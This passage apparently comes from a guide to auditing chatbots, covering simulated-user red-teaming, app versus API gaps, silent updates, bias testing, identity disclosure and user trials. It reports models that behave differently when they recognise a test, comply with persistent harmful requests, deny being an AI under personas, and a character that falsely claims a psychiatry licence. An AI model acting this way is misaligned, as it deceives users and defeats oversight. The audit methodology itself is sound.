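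Simulated users also behave in ways that people do not. One of Kirgis and colleagues' simulated users told GPT-5 that it was calling a crisis line, then that it was in an ambulance, and then that it had reached the hospital, and it kept typing throughout. GPT-5 responded warmly at each stage. The researchers reasonably fault the chatbot for not noticing that the story was implausible, but a real person in that condition would probably have stopped typing. The final turns of such a conversation are therefore poor evidence of how the product treats someone in crisis.

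The failure rate depends largely on the kind of user being simulated. Steel and colleagues' program played a determined person who knew something about overcoming a chatbot's resistance. Their rates apply to that kind of user, and a worried pupil who asks a question once would probably meet far fewer failures. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which may make a product look safer than it is.

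Discarding conversations can also distort the result. Only about 58% of Steel and colleagues' attempts passed their checks, usually because the program playing the user had written in the wrong language or revealed the test. The program has more chances to make a mistake in a longer conversation, and conversations are longest when the product keeps refusing. Suppose 3% of the program's messages contain a mistake, and the product complies after two turns in half of the conversations and refuses for all 20 turns in the other half. About 94% of the short conversations would be kept but only 54% of the long ones, so the measured rate of failure, meaning compliance, would be 63% instead of 50%. The audit does not report whether this happened. An auditor can check for it by reporting how many conversations were discarded for each product and at which turn.

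### Why the API is a poor stand-in for the app

Researchers often test through the API because it is cheap and fast. Steel and colleagues spent about $42 on API access for their whole audit, including the grading, while Kirgis and colleagues' research assistants had to copy messages into the app by hand. But the app and the API often give different results, so an API test may not show what app users get.

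In the most careful comparison, Wang and colleagues tested seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, social bias and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user). They sent each question to the app and the API five times. All seven systems scored higher through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Two tries at the same question also agreed slightly more often through the API (96.9% of the time) than in the app (94.8%).

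The gap between API and app scores varies too much for an auditor to correct an API score by subtracting 3.4 points. The largest gap was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of whether a chatbot takes the user's side in a personal dispute whichever side the user is on. On some other benchmarks, the app scored higher. On questions about social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%), so a buyer who used the API scores to pick the less biased chatbot would have chosen the wrong one.

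The researchers tried to make each API behave like its app by adding publicly circulated versions of the app's hidden instructions. The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness and reasoning settings did not explain the gap either. The cause may be a part of the app that outsiders cannot see. Wang and colleagues also could not rule out that the companies run slightly different models in the two places. Their results come from standard test questions, and their ChatGPT accounts were on the Enterprise plan, which few families have.

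They had also switched off web search in the apps where they could, to keep the comparison fair. But search can change the result. Encarnación and colleagues found that ChatGPT's app was less accurate than the API on two benchmarks when search was off. With search on, accuracy fell by up to 8 points, and on one benchmark the app overtook the API. Each change an auditor makes to the app to match the API also makes it less like the app that people use.

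For safety claims, the API can be misleading in either direction. These are the shares of conversations in which Steel and colleagues' simulated user obtained the harmful content, with 60 conversations in each cell:

| Product | Through the API | In the app | Model behind the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% | Mostly GPT-5.3-mini, sometimes GPT-5.5 |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% | Gemini 3.5 Flash or 3.1 Flash Lite |
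| Claude | 2% | 7% | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% | Not disclosed |

The differences for Gemini and Claude are small enough to be chance. ChatGPT's drop from 62% to 38% is larger, but it could come from the app's extra safeguards, a change of model or both, as Steel and colleagues point out. They tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, while their free account in the app received the smaller GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and the more powerful GPT-5.5 the rest.

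Whether this confusion matters depends on the claim. If OpenAI claimed that its app was safe for people with free accounts, the 38% would be the relevant figure, whatever the reason for it. But the comparison could not support or refute a claim that OpenAI's safeguards prevented a third of failures. Paying users may get a different model, so the 38% does not necessarily apply to them.

An API test can also exaggerate how much a product has improved for its users. Kirgis and colleagues scored each reply for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and gave stronger examples more weight. Through the API, GPT-4o averaged 12.7 points a turn and GPT-5 averaged 2.0, a reduction of 85%. In the app, the averages were 7.4 and 2.3, a reduction of 69%.

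The API is still useful for finding which subjects cause failures. An auditor could send 5,000 messages through it, then repeat a few hundred of them in the app. A failure found through the API should count against the app only after someone has reproduced it there, and a clean API test should not be treated as evidence that the app is safe.

### Products that change under the same name

The results of a scripted test apply only to the version that was running at the time. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with those of a mid-August test that used the same 14 openings. The model's name in the API had not changed, and GPT-5 graded both sets. In August, the model behind that name scored about ten times as high for harmful behaviours as for protective ones, such as challenging a false belief. In October, the protective score was higher.

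OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that the company began updating GPT-5 Instant on 3 October to respond better to people in distress, although Kirgis and colleagues present their finding as a warning about unannounced changes. The update is the most likely explanation for what they found, because the API name they used was supposed to follow whatever model ChatGPT was running. OpenAI's tests also support this explanation. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable replies in deliberately difficult conversations involving delusions or mania rose from 27% to 93% between the August and October versions.

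Testers learn of other changes only afterwards. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on a problem at one of its settings, and it restored the old level on 4 February. Anyone who tested the app at that setting between those dates was testing a model that worked for less time than OpenAI intended. An API name can also switch to a new model during a study. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the name Wang and colleagues used for GPT-5.3 Instant switched to a newer version on 16 March 2026, ten days after they began collecting data. Because they sent each question to the app and the API together, the switch should have affected both about equally. If they had tested the API in early March and the app in April, they could have mistaken the update for a difference between the app and the API.

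To reduce this risk, the auditor should save the date, time and any version label with each reply, and alternate between products instead of finishing one before starting the next. Sending the same 50 messages every day also helps, because a sudden jump in the results suggests the product has changed.

An auditor can use the same design to check whether an announced fix works. The auditor reruns the original script on the new version and has graders mark the old and new replies together, so that a change in their standards is not mistaken for a change in the product. Steel and colleagues did something similar when Google released a new Gemini model during their audit. The overall failure rate only went from 58% to 62%, but failures fell from 10 of 12 conversations to 4 of 12 for self-harm and rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6 for the bullying of children. It would have been true to advertise a 60%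 reduction in self-harm failures, as Google could have done, or to report six times as many bullying failures, as a critic could have. Both figures come from very few conversations, and the bullying result covers a single request in two languages.

A vendor may also fix only the examples it has seen. To detect this, the auditor can publish half of the script and keep the other half private. Suppose Tern fails on 40% of messages in both halves. If, after the vendor announces a fix, failures drop to 10% on the published half but only to 35% on the private half, the vendor has mostly fixed the published examples rather than the underlying problem. The retest should also include harmless messages on the same subject, because the quickest way to stop a dangerous reply is to make the product refuse the whole subject.

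### The dispute over GPT-5

In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that GPT-5 was less safe than GPT-4o, the model it had replaced. The group sent each model 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, according to Quinn in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful replies (53%) and GPT-4o gave 52 (43%).

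The numbers are less clear than that. If we treat the two sets of replies as independent samples, the combined rate of harmful replies is 115 out of 240, or 47.9%, and the usual test gives

*z* = (0.525 − 0.433) / √(0.479 × 0.521 × (1/120 + 1/120)) ≈ 1.4.

The conventional threshold for statistical significance is 1.96. If the models were equally harmful, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 16% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 points in GPT-5's favour to 22 points against it. The test therefore does not establish that GPT-5 was worse, but its result is hard to reconcile with GPT-5 being more than about 3 points safer on these prompts.

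Treating the samples as independent is not quite right, however, because the group's examples compare how the two models answered the same prompt. Some prompts are likely to produce a harmful reply from almost any model and others from none, and neither kind helps to tell the models apart. A paired test uses only the prompts on which they differed. If *b* is the number on which only GPT-5 was harmful, and *c* the number on which only GPT-4o was, then

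*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

The difference *b* − *c* is 63 − 52 = 11, but we cannot work out *b* + *c* from the totals. The evidence could be strong (*z* = 3.3), if GPT-5 was harmful on every prompt where GPT-4o was and on 11 others, or weak (*z* = 1.0), if the models were never harmful on the same prompt. With this formula, *z* reaches the threshold if the models differed on 31 prompts or fewer. An exact version of the test, which is safer with such small numbers, requires 25 or fewer. Anyone with the graded replies could count these prompts in a few minutes, but the news reports give only the totals. A new test without pairing would need about 460 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

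The group also found that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of its replies, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The effect on safety is less clear, because an offer to continue could lead to more dangerous detail or to a list of helplines. To tell which, the group would need to grade the offers separately. OpenAI later treated a related habit as a flaw, and in March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…".

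In the statement that Landymore quotes from *The Guardian*, OpenAI did not dispute the counts. It objected that the researchers had used the API, without the app's additional safeguards. It also said the study did not cover improvements from early October, including the updated model, automatic switching to safer models and parental controls.

The first objection is a good one because the app and the API often differ. It applies especially to the group's wider claim, as summarised in MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025), that GPT-5 is more harmful "when integrated into ChatGPT", which an API test cannot support. But OpenAI's reply does not show that GPT-5 would have done better in the app. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, moving from the API to the app greatly reduced GPT-4o's harmful behaviour and slightly increased GPT-5's. If the same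 had happened with the group's prompts, GPT-5 would have looked even worse next to GPT-4o. The two studies covered different subjects, so this is only a reason not to assume that GPT-5 would have compared better in the app.

The second objection limits the finding but doesn't refute it. People had been using GPT-5 since August, and the October update didn't change the answers they got before it. But the group published its results on 14 October, 11 days after the update began, so the results may no longer have described ChatGPT accurately.

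It is also unclear which of OpenAI's claims the test was supposed to check. OpenAI introduced a new method of safety training with GPT-5 and wrote that it "substantially improves both safety and helpfulness" compared with training a model to refuse. In its published results, OpenAI compared GPT-5 Thinking with an older reasoning model, o3, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. The group's result could therefore be correct without contradicting OpenAI's comparison, which does not answer the group's criticism.

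Testing GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app and through the API on the same day would have settled most of this. With three tries at each of the 120 prompts, the test would have taken 1,440 replies. It is no longer possible because OpenAI removed both models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

### From scripted failures to real users

A scripted test measures how often a product fails once a certain kind of conversation has begun. To find how often users meet the failure, an auditor also needs to know how common such conversations are:

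failures per conversation = share of conversations of that kind × failure rate within them.

Suppose Tern misses 16% of scripted conversations in which a teenager is in danger. If one in 1,000 real conversations involves a teenager in danger, Tern misses 16 in every 100,000 conversations. If one in 20,000 does, it misses fewer than one in every 100,000. The scripted test would give the same result in both cases, because the auditor decided how many dangerous conversations to include.

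The measured failure rate also depends on the mix of messages in the script. Tern might miss 4% of explicit statements and 40% of indirect hints, so a script with equal numbers of each would give a failure rate of 22%. The true rate is about 36% if nine in ten real teenagers hint, but only about 8% if nine in ten are explicit. The auditor can report the two rates separately, so that anyone who later learns how often teenagers hint can calculate the overall rate.

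As with the test of ChatGPT for Teens, auditors can't learn from this what happens after the reply, because the 13-year-old is invented and can't act on it. They can still send the same request to a search engine to check whether the chatbot provided anything that wasn't already easy to find.

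## Testing claims about groups and about what the system says it is

Tern's brochure tells schools that the chatbot "works equally well for every pupil". An auditor can test this promise by using scripted accounts to send the same requests as different kinds of pupil and comparing the results. Vendors also make claims about what a product is, such as "a companion, not a clinician". To test those, an auditor has to look at how the chatbot describes itself and what its users come to believe about it.

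### Changing one thing at a time

In a paired test, the auditor sends two messages that differ only in something that signals a group, such as a name, a dialect or the face in a photograph. The auditor should also send some identical pairs to measure how much the replies vary by chance. If Tern changes its grade on 10% of essays when it grades the same essay twice, and on 12% when the name is switched, that is very weak evidence that the name affects the grade. The evidence would be stronger if nearly all the changes went against the same group.

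Changing only one thing is difficult. A first name can suggest a person's age and social class as well as their ethnicity, so the auditor needs many names for each group. Photographs of two people may also differ in lighting and camera quality.

Dialect is even harder to test. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examines a dataset used in earlier audits, which pairs tweets in African American English with "translations" into standard American English by paid online workers. The workers had instructions to correct punctuation, remove emoticons and keep most swear words, but they often removed the swear words too. Language models tend to answer abusive text with more abusive text, so an auditor using these pairs could mistake a reaction to swearing for prejudice against a dialect.

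### Amazon's shopping chatbot

Harvey and colleagues avoided this problem in their audit of Rufus, the chatbot in Amazon's shopping app. They started from questions that Amazon had published as examples, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean. Software based on linguists' records of English grammar then rewrote each question in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. The researchers also made each version less formal in steps, first removing capital letters, then removing punctuation, then adding typing errors. This produced 720 prompts, or 30 questions in 24 versions each. They typed every prompt into the app by hand from a new account, clearing the chat history each time, and noted whether each response was unsure or wrong.

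Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard versions. A prominent cause was the missing word "is", which African American and Singaporean English often leave out. When questions about a particular product lacked the word, Rufus got 25 of 36 cases wrong (69%) because it searched for other products instead of answering. It got only 6 of 108 cases wrong (6%) when the word was included, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?" This specific finding is more useful than an overall score because it shows Amazon what to fix.

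The gap is much too large to be chance, but the 69% could change with other questions, because the 144 prompts seem to come from only six questions in 24 versions each. The audit also provides little evidence about Chicano English, because the software left many of those prompts identical to the originals.

Harvey and colleagues warn that tests with software-written text show bias against certain kinds of text, not against the people who speak a dialect. Those speakers may write to a chatbot more formally than they talk. The researchers think it is better to recruit speakers to write the questions, though this costs more.

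They also tried a cheaper method, building a copy of Rufus from another company's model and instructions that someone had posted online as Amazon's. The copy agreed with the real product more than 90% of the time on whether an answer was unsure, but that figure, unlike Cohen's kappa, does not correct for chance agreement. The copy also had no access to Amazon's product pages, so testing it could not reveal wrong answers about products.

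### Groups within groups

A product can treat girls and boys equally, and treat native and non-native speakers equally, and still fail one combination of them. Suppose an auditor sends Tern one question from each of 1,000 pupils and counts the right answers:

| | Girls | Boys | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in first language | 368 of 400 (92%) | 352 of 400 (88%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Writing in second language | 82 of 100 (82%) | 98 of 100 (98%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
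| All | 450 of 500 (90%) | 450 of 500 (90%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

A system can be right 90% of the time for girls, for boys, for people writing in their first language and for people writing in a second, yet still give girls writing in a second language wrong answers nine times as often as boys who do the same. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found a real case in 2018 when they tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Quartz reports that such software was wrong up to a third of the time for darker-skinned women and nearly perfect for light-skinned men.

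Results from small groups have wide confidence intervals. The 82% in the table has an interval from 74% to 90%. If the auditor had tested only 200 pupils, about 20 would have been girls writing in a second language. With 16 right answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 58% to 92%. The auditor would not be able to tell whether Tern served these girls as well as everyone else or failed two in five of them, and the vendor could truthfully report "no significant difference".

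The remedy is to recruit a fixed number of pupils from each group instead of sampling at random from all pupils. With about 140 pupils from a group, a measured rate of 90% has a margin of error of five percentage points. If a group makes up 2% of pupils, a random sample would need about 7,000 pupils to include 140 from that group.

Showing that Tern serves two groups equally takes even more data, because the auditor has to rule out any gap large enough to matter. If both groups get right answers 90% of the time, the auditor needs about 770 pupils in each to bring the margin of error on the difference down to three points.

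Testing many groups creates the opposite danger. If Tern treats everyone alike and an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant, and a critic could publish only that one. The auditor should name the groups in advance or correct for the number of comparisons, as Harvey and colleagues did.

### What "unbiased" can mean

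Suppose Tern's vendor advertises that its alerts to parents are "unbiased". Tern has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 98% for two groups of teenagers, so its error rates are equal. But 2% of conversations in group A involve danger, compared with 0.5% in group B. The formula for precision gives

group A: 0.80 × 0.02 / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98) = 45%

group B: 0.80 × 0.005 / (0.80 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.995) = 17%.

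An alert is much more likely to be false in group B than in group A, and a parent in group B could reasonably call that biased. The vendor could raise group B's precision to 45% by increasing specificity for that group to 99.5%, but then the two groups' error rates would no longer be equal. Tern can't have equal recall, specificity and precision across the groups as long as danger is more common in one of them and Tern makes some false alarms. Someone else might think "unbiased" means sending alerts about the same share of each group's conversations. Tern fails that test too, with alerts in 3.6% of group A's conversations and 2.4% of group B's.

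An auditor should therefore ask the vendor which meaning it intended. If the vendor will not say, the auditor can test each meaning a customer might reasonably have in mind and report the results separately.

### IntelliVision's "zero" bias

IntelliVision, a California company, sold face recognition software for home security systems that let people scan their faces to get access. On its website, the company promised "zero gender or racial bias" and said it had trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* alleges that the company used images of about 100,000 people and variants generated from those images.

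The best evidence came from a public test that IntelliVision had chosen to enter. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tests face recognition software. Its results showed that IntelliVision's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The software also ranked outside the top 100 at matching two images of the same person, although the company had told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no testing to support its claims about accuracy or bias.

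The complaint does not give the size of the differences between groups, and it uses region of birth, which is only a rough stand-in for race. Any real difference refutes a claim of "zero", so neither limitation matters much here, but both would matter if the company had promised only small differences. The complaint also does not describe anyone the software locked out or any stranger it let in, so it establishes that a claim about the product was false but does not measure what happened to users.

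All five commissioners supported the case, but Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that it did not settle what "bias" means. Unequal error rates are one definition, and others might depend on the developers' intentions or how carefully they tried to avoid disparities. Ferguson voted for the bias charge because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, and therefore needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation. This is one commissioner's reasoning, but it follows the FTC's usual approach to ambiguous advertising and gives vendors a good reason to define their terms.

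IntelliVision settled, and the FTC approved the final order in January 2025. The order bars the company from claiming that its face recognition is unbiased unless it has competent and reliable testing. The order lasts 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

### What companies leave out of their own tests

AI developers test their models for bias, but often not in the situations where people use them. *Teaching Parrots to See Red* (Shieh and Monroe-White, 2025) reviews ten self-audits that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic published with their models. The audits contained 23 evaluations of social bias and discrimination, 17 of which assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke a biased reply or started from openly harmful material such as hate speech.

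Shieh and Monroe-White found that the audits left out ordinary uses in education, creative writing and public policy. They point to outside studies of such uses. In one, a model that wrote résumés for people with different names gave the women less work experience than the men. In another, researchers asked for a story about a star student who helps a struggling one. One model made John the star and Maria, who had recently moved from Mexico, the struggling student.

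No filter for offensive language would catch the story about Maria, and there is nothing wrong with it on its own. The harm comes when pupils with names like hers keep appearing as the one who needs help. To measure this, an auditor could request 500 such stories and count how often names associated with each group appear in each role. The auditor also has to choose a baseline. If a third of the characters have Latino names, the simplest baseline is that a third of the stars and a third of the strugglers do too.

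The review is limited because half of its ten audits came from Anthropic. The documents it examined are also mostly from 2023 and 2024, so it cannot show what newer system cards contain. Some of the evaluations were closer to real decisions than the overall criticism suggests. For example, Anthropic changed the race, age and gender of imaginary job applicants and compared the model's recommendations. Vendors still need tests with hostile users to support claims about misuse, but those tests can't support a claim that a product treats ordinary users equally.

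### Asking a chatbot what it is

A chatbot may present itself as a human, a friend, a therapist or a licensed professional. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes questions about identity from questions about a role. It argues that a chatbot should always answer "Are you a human?" truthfully, but may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" because it can play that part while remaining an AI.

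The distinction is helpful, but a professional licence fits neither category well. A chatbot can play a doctor, but whether it holds a licence is a matter of fact, and a false answer can affect someone's medical decisions. A vendor's own promises can also make a role question worth testing. For example, OpenAI does not want its model for teenagers to claim to be their friend, so an auditor can fairly ask the model whether it is the user's friend.

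Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, asked a range of models about their identity in about 7,000 text and 42,000 voice tests. Models instructed to be a helpful assistant often disclosed that they were AI. Disclosure was much less common when the instructions gave them a human character such as "a female called Jane", and it almost disappeared when the instructions forbade it. A label on the screen is only a partial solution, because companies that build on a model can leave it out, users stop noticing it, and a telephone call has no screen.

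Professional roles have a similar effect. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, gave 16 models the role of an experienced professional and asked four questions about their knowledge and expertise, starting with how they had acquired it. The questions did not ask directly whether the model was an AI. These are the shares of answers in which the models acknowledged it anyway:

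| Role in the instructions | Answers that disclosed AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

A vendor that tested only the plain assistant, with no assigned role, would report that it almost always discloses being an AI. In a separate experiment with the neurosurgeon role, Diep added the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly", and disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. This suggests that vendors can fix much of the problem by adding one specific sentence. But Diep's instructions explicitly gave the models a human career, and the tests did not use consumer apps, so the percentages do not measure how often any product fails to disclose.

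The timing of the question can also change the result. The neurosurgeon persona disclosed being an AI in only 3.8% of answers to the first question, but in about 31% of answers to the other three. Diep always asked the questions in the same order, so the rise could come from their content or from the growing conversation. An auditor can separate the two by asking the same question at the first, tenth and fortieth turns, using a separate conversation each time because an early answer may affect later ones. The auditor should also vary how sincere the question sounds. Someone who types "stop the game, I need to know if you're a real doctor" has left the role-play, so a chatbot that stays in character has failed more seriously.

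### Characters that users create

Character.AI users have created more than 18 million characters for others to talk to. Auditors can't test them all, so how they sample largely determines the result. Searching for "therapist" shows what a person looking for help would find. A random sample would consist mostly of characters that hardly anyone uses, while a sample weighted by use shows what people are more likely to encounter. TechSpot reports that one character calling itself a licensed therapist had exchanged 46 million messages.

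*No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) tested five of the most-used therapist characters on the platform. Five characters are enough to show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, which published the work with the Consumer Federation of America, warns that safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on, so long conversations matter here too.

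On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind the site, for practising medicine without a licence. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes a scripted test. An investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The investigator reported feeling sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression, offered an assessment, and said that assessing whether medication could help was within its remit as a doctor. When the investigator asked about a Pennsylvania licence, Emilie claimed to have one and gave an invalid licence number.

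The company declined to discuss the lawsuit. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, it said that its user-created characters are "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying". It added that every chat carries a clear notice telling users that they are not talking to a real person and should not depend on a character for professional advice. According to the law firm Dechert, the defence is that people who know a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

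One conversation is enough to show that a character claimed a licence, and Pennsylvania's law does not require the state to prove that anyone was injured. It is unclear from the complaint whether Emilie's creator wrote the claim into the character's instructions or the model generated it without such an instruction. A fuller audit could test whether the model does this by creating several characters with different descriptions, none mentioning a licence, and asking each about its qualifications.

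The complaint's account of the conversation also doesn't mention any disclaimers on the investigator's screen. According to Futurism, Character.AI had earlier said that it added a stronger warning to characters with words such as "therapist" or "doctor" in their names. Emilie has such a word only in its description. If the rule still worked that way, Emilie's users may have seen only the general disclaimer. An auditor could check this by making two characters that differ only in name.

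No ruling in the case seems to have appeared by early December. Texas has also opened an investigation into Character.AI over chatbots that pose as mental health professionals, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other groups asked the FTC and every state to investigate both Character.AI and Meta. That request is not an enforcement action and does not show that either company broke the law.

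A bill that passed the New York Senate in May 2026 would stop chatbot operators from escaping liability by telling users they are talking to a machine. By November, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

### What users believe

Character.AI's defence depends on what its users understand, which neither a transcript nor a screenshot of a disclaimer can show. A user may miss the disclaimer, fail to understand it, or understand it and then believe the character's denial. Diep cites an experiment in which an authoritative style made people trust a chatbot more, and warning them beforehand about possible errors did not reduce their trust.

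An auditor can use a randomised experiment to measure what users believe about a system. Suppose 900 adults each talk to a therapist character for 20 minutes and ask about its qualifications. A third of them see no disclaimer, and a third see one at the foot of the chat. The character tells the rest that it is an AI with no licence. Afterwards, everyone describes in their own words who was replying, and then says whether they think a licensed professional wrote or checked the replies.

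| Version | Believed a professional was involved |
|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 24% |
| Disclaimer at the foot of the chat | 19% |
| Explanation by the character | 6% |

In these invented results, the disclaimer at the foot lowers false belief by 5 points, but the confidence interval runs from a 2-point increase to a 12-point reduction, so the disclaimer may not work at all. The character's own explanation lowers false belief by 18 points, with an interval from about 12 to 24. If 70% of the people in the second group remember seeing the disclaimer, the vendor could truthfully advertise that most users notice it, even though nearly one in five still holds the false belief.

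The auditor should ask these questions after the conversation, because by then a character has had time to contradict the disclaimer. It also helps to ask what people would do next, such as whether they would still see a doctor, since someone can know that a chatbot is a machine and follow its advice anyway. For ethical reasons, the participants would have to be healthy adults who learn the truth at the end. They may be harder to mislead than teenagers or people in distress, so the experiment could make a disclaimer look more effective than it is.

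Critics can make the opposite mistake by assuming that everyone who talks to such a character is deceived. Emilie had about 45,500 interactions by mid-April 2026, but some of the users were probably enjoying a story they knew was fiction. Their transcripts could look exactly like those of people who thought they had found a psychiatrist.

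## Trials with real users

Real users misread replies, leave out symptoms and ignore good advice, which a scripted account cannot do. To find out whether a product changes what people know or do, an auditor can run a randomised trial, in which chance decides who uses the product and who uses something else.

### How a randomised trial works

Suppose Tern's vendor advertises that the chatbot helps pupils pass maths tests. Pupils who choose to use Tern may be keener than those who don't, so comparing the two groups would prove little. An auditor could instead recruit 400 pupils and randomly assign half of them to Tern. The groups would then differ in keenness only by chance, and a confidence interval accounts for chance differences.

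The other 200 pupils need a comparator, and the choice can decide the result. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews trials of companion chatbots and loneliness. In one set of experiments, talking to a chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting a chatbot daily helped less than texting a human peer, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. A vendor and a critic could therefore each truthfully cite the result that suits them. Unless the claim names a comparator, the fairest choice is usually whatever people would do without the product.

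As with thresholds and groups, the auditor should choose and publish the main outcome measure and the analysis plan before collecting any data. Researchers call this preregistration.

Dropout can undo the benefit of random assignment. Say 40 of the 200 Tern pupils find the chatbot confusing and leave the trial, while only ten leave the other group. Of those who remain, 96 of 160 Tern pupils (60%) and 95 of 190 others (50%) pass the test, so Tern seems to be ahead by ten points. Suppose the auditor then obtains the missing results from the school and finds that ten of the 40 passed, as did five of the ten. The totals are now 106 of 200 (53%) and 100 of 200 (50%). An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they stopped using the product. It measures the effect of giving Tern to pupils, which is what a school would want to know.

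A trial with real users tests the person and the product together. Tern could give perfect explanations that pupils don't understand, or mediocre ones that prompt them to work out the rest, and testing the chatbot alone wouldn't reveal either.

### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) demonstrates this most clearly. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they had the symptoms, choose a response and name the conditions they had considered.

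The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 answers per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

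| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer included one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right response | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

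On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users', which puts its success rate at no more than about 48%. Chatbot users and the control group did about equally well at choosing how to respond, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

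The table shows where the models' knowledge was lost. Some of it never came up, because participants left out symptoms. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant supplied more later. The rest was lost when participants had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

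In the best-known example, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, symptoms from the scenario the doctors had written about bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and consider a painkiller, and the other to go to an emergency department. Only the second participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign, so GPT-4o was arguably right to treat the messages differently. Bean and colleagues, however, present this as inconsistent advice on very similar messages. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told The New York Times in *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). GPT-4o should have asked the first participant how the headache had started before giving advice, as a doctor would have done.

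Tests without real users did not predict these failures. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about conditions for which people using them scored below 20%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and it did badly on different scenarios from people. So even if the simulated users in the previous sections are good at provoking bad replies, they may tell us little about how people use the help a model gives them.

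The trial was carefully run. Only 101 participants dropped out after assignment, in similar numbers across the four groups. The researchers preregistered their plan and disclosed that they changed the rule for ending data collection after technical faults forced them to replace some participants. The trial's main weakness is that the participants were not ill. They earned £2.25 for imagining symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or read the answer more carefully. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that listed many conditions had an advantage over participants, who listed 1.33 on average. Neither problem explains why people with chatbots did worse than the control group, which had the same task and pay.

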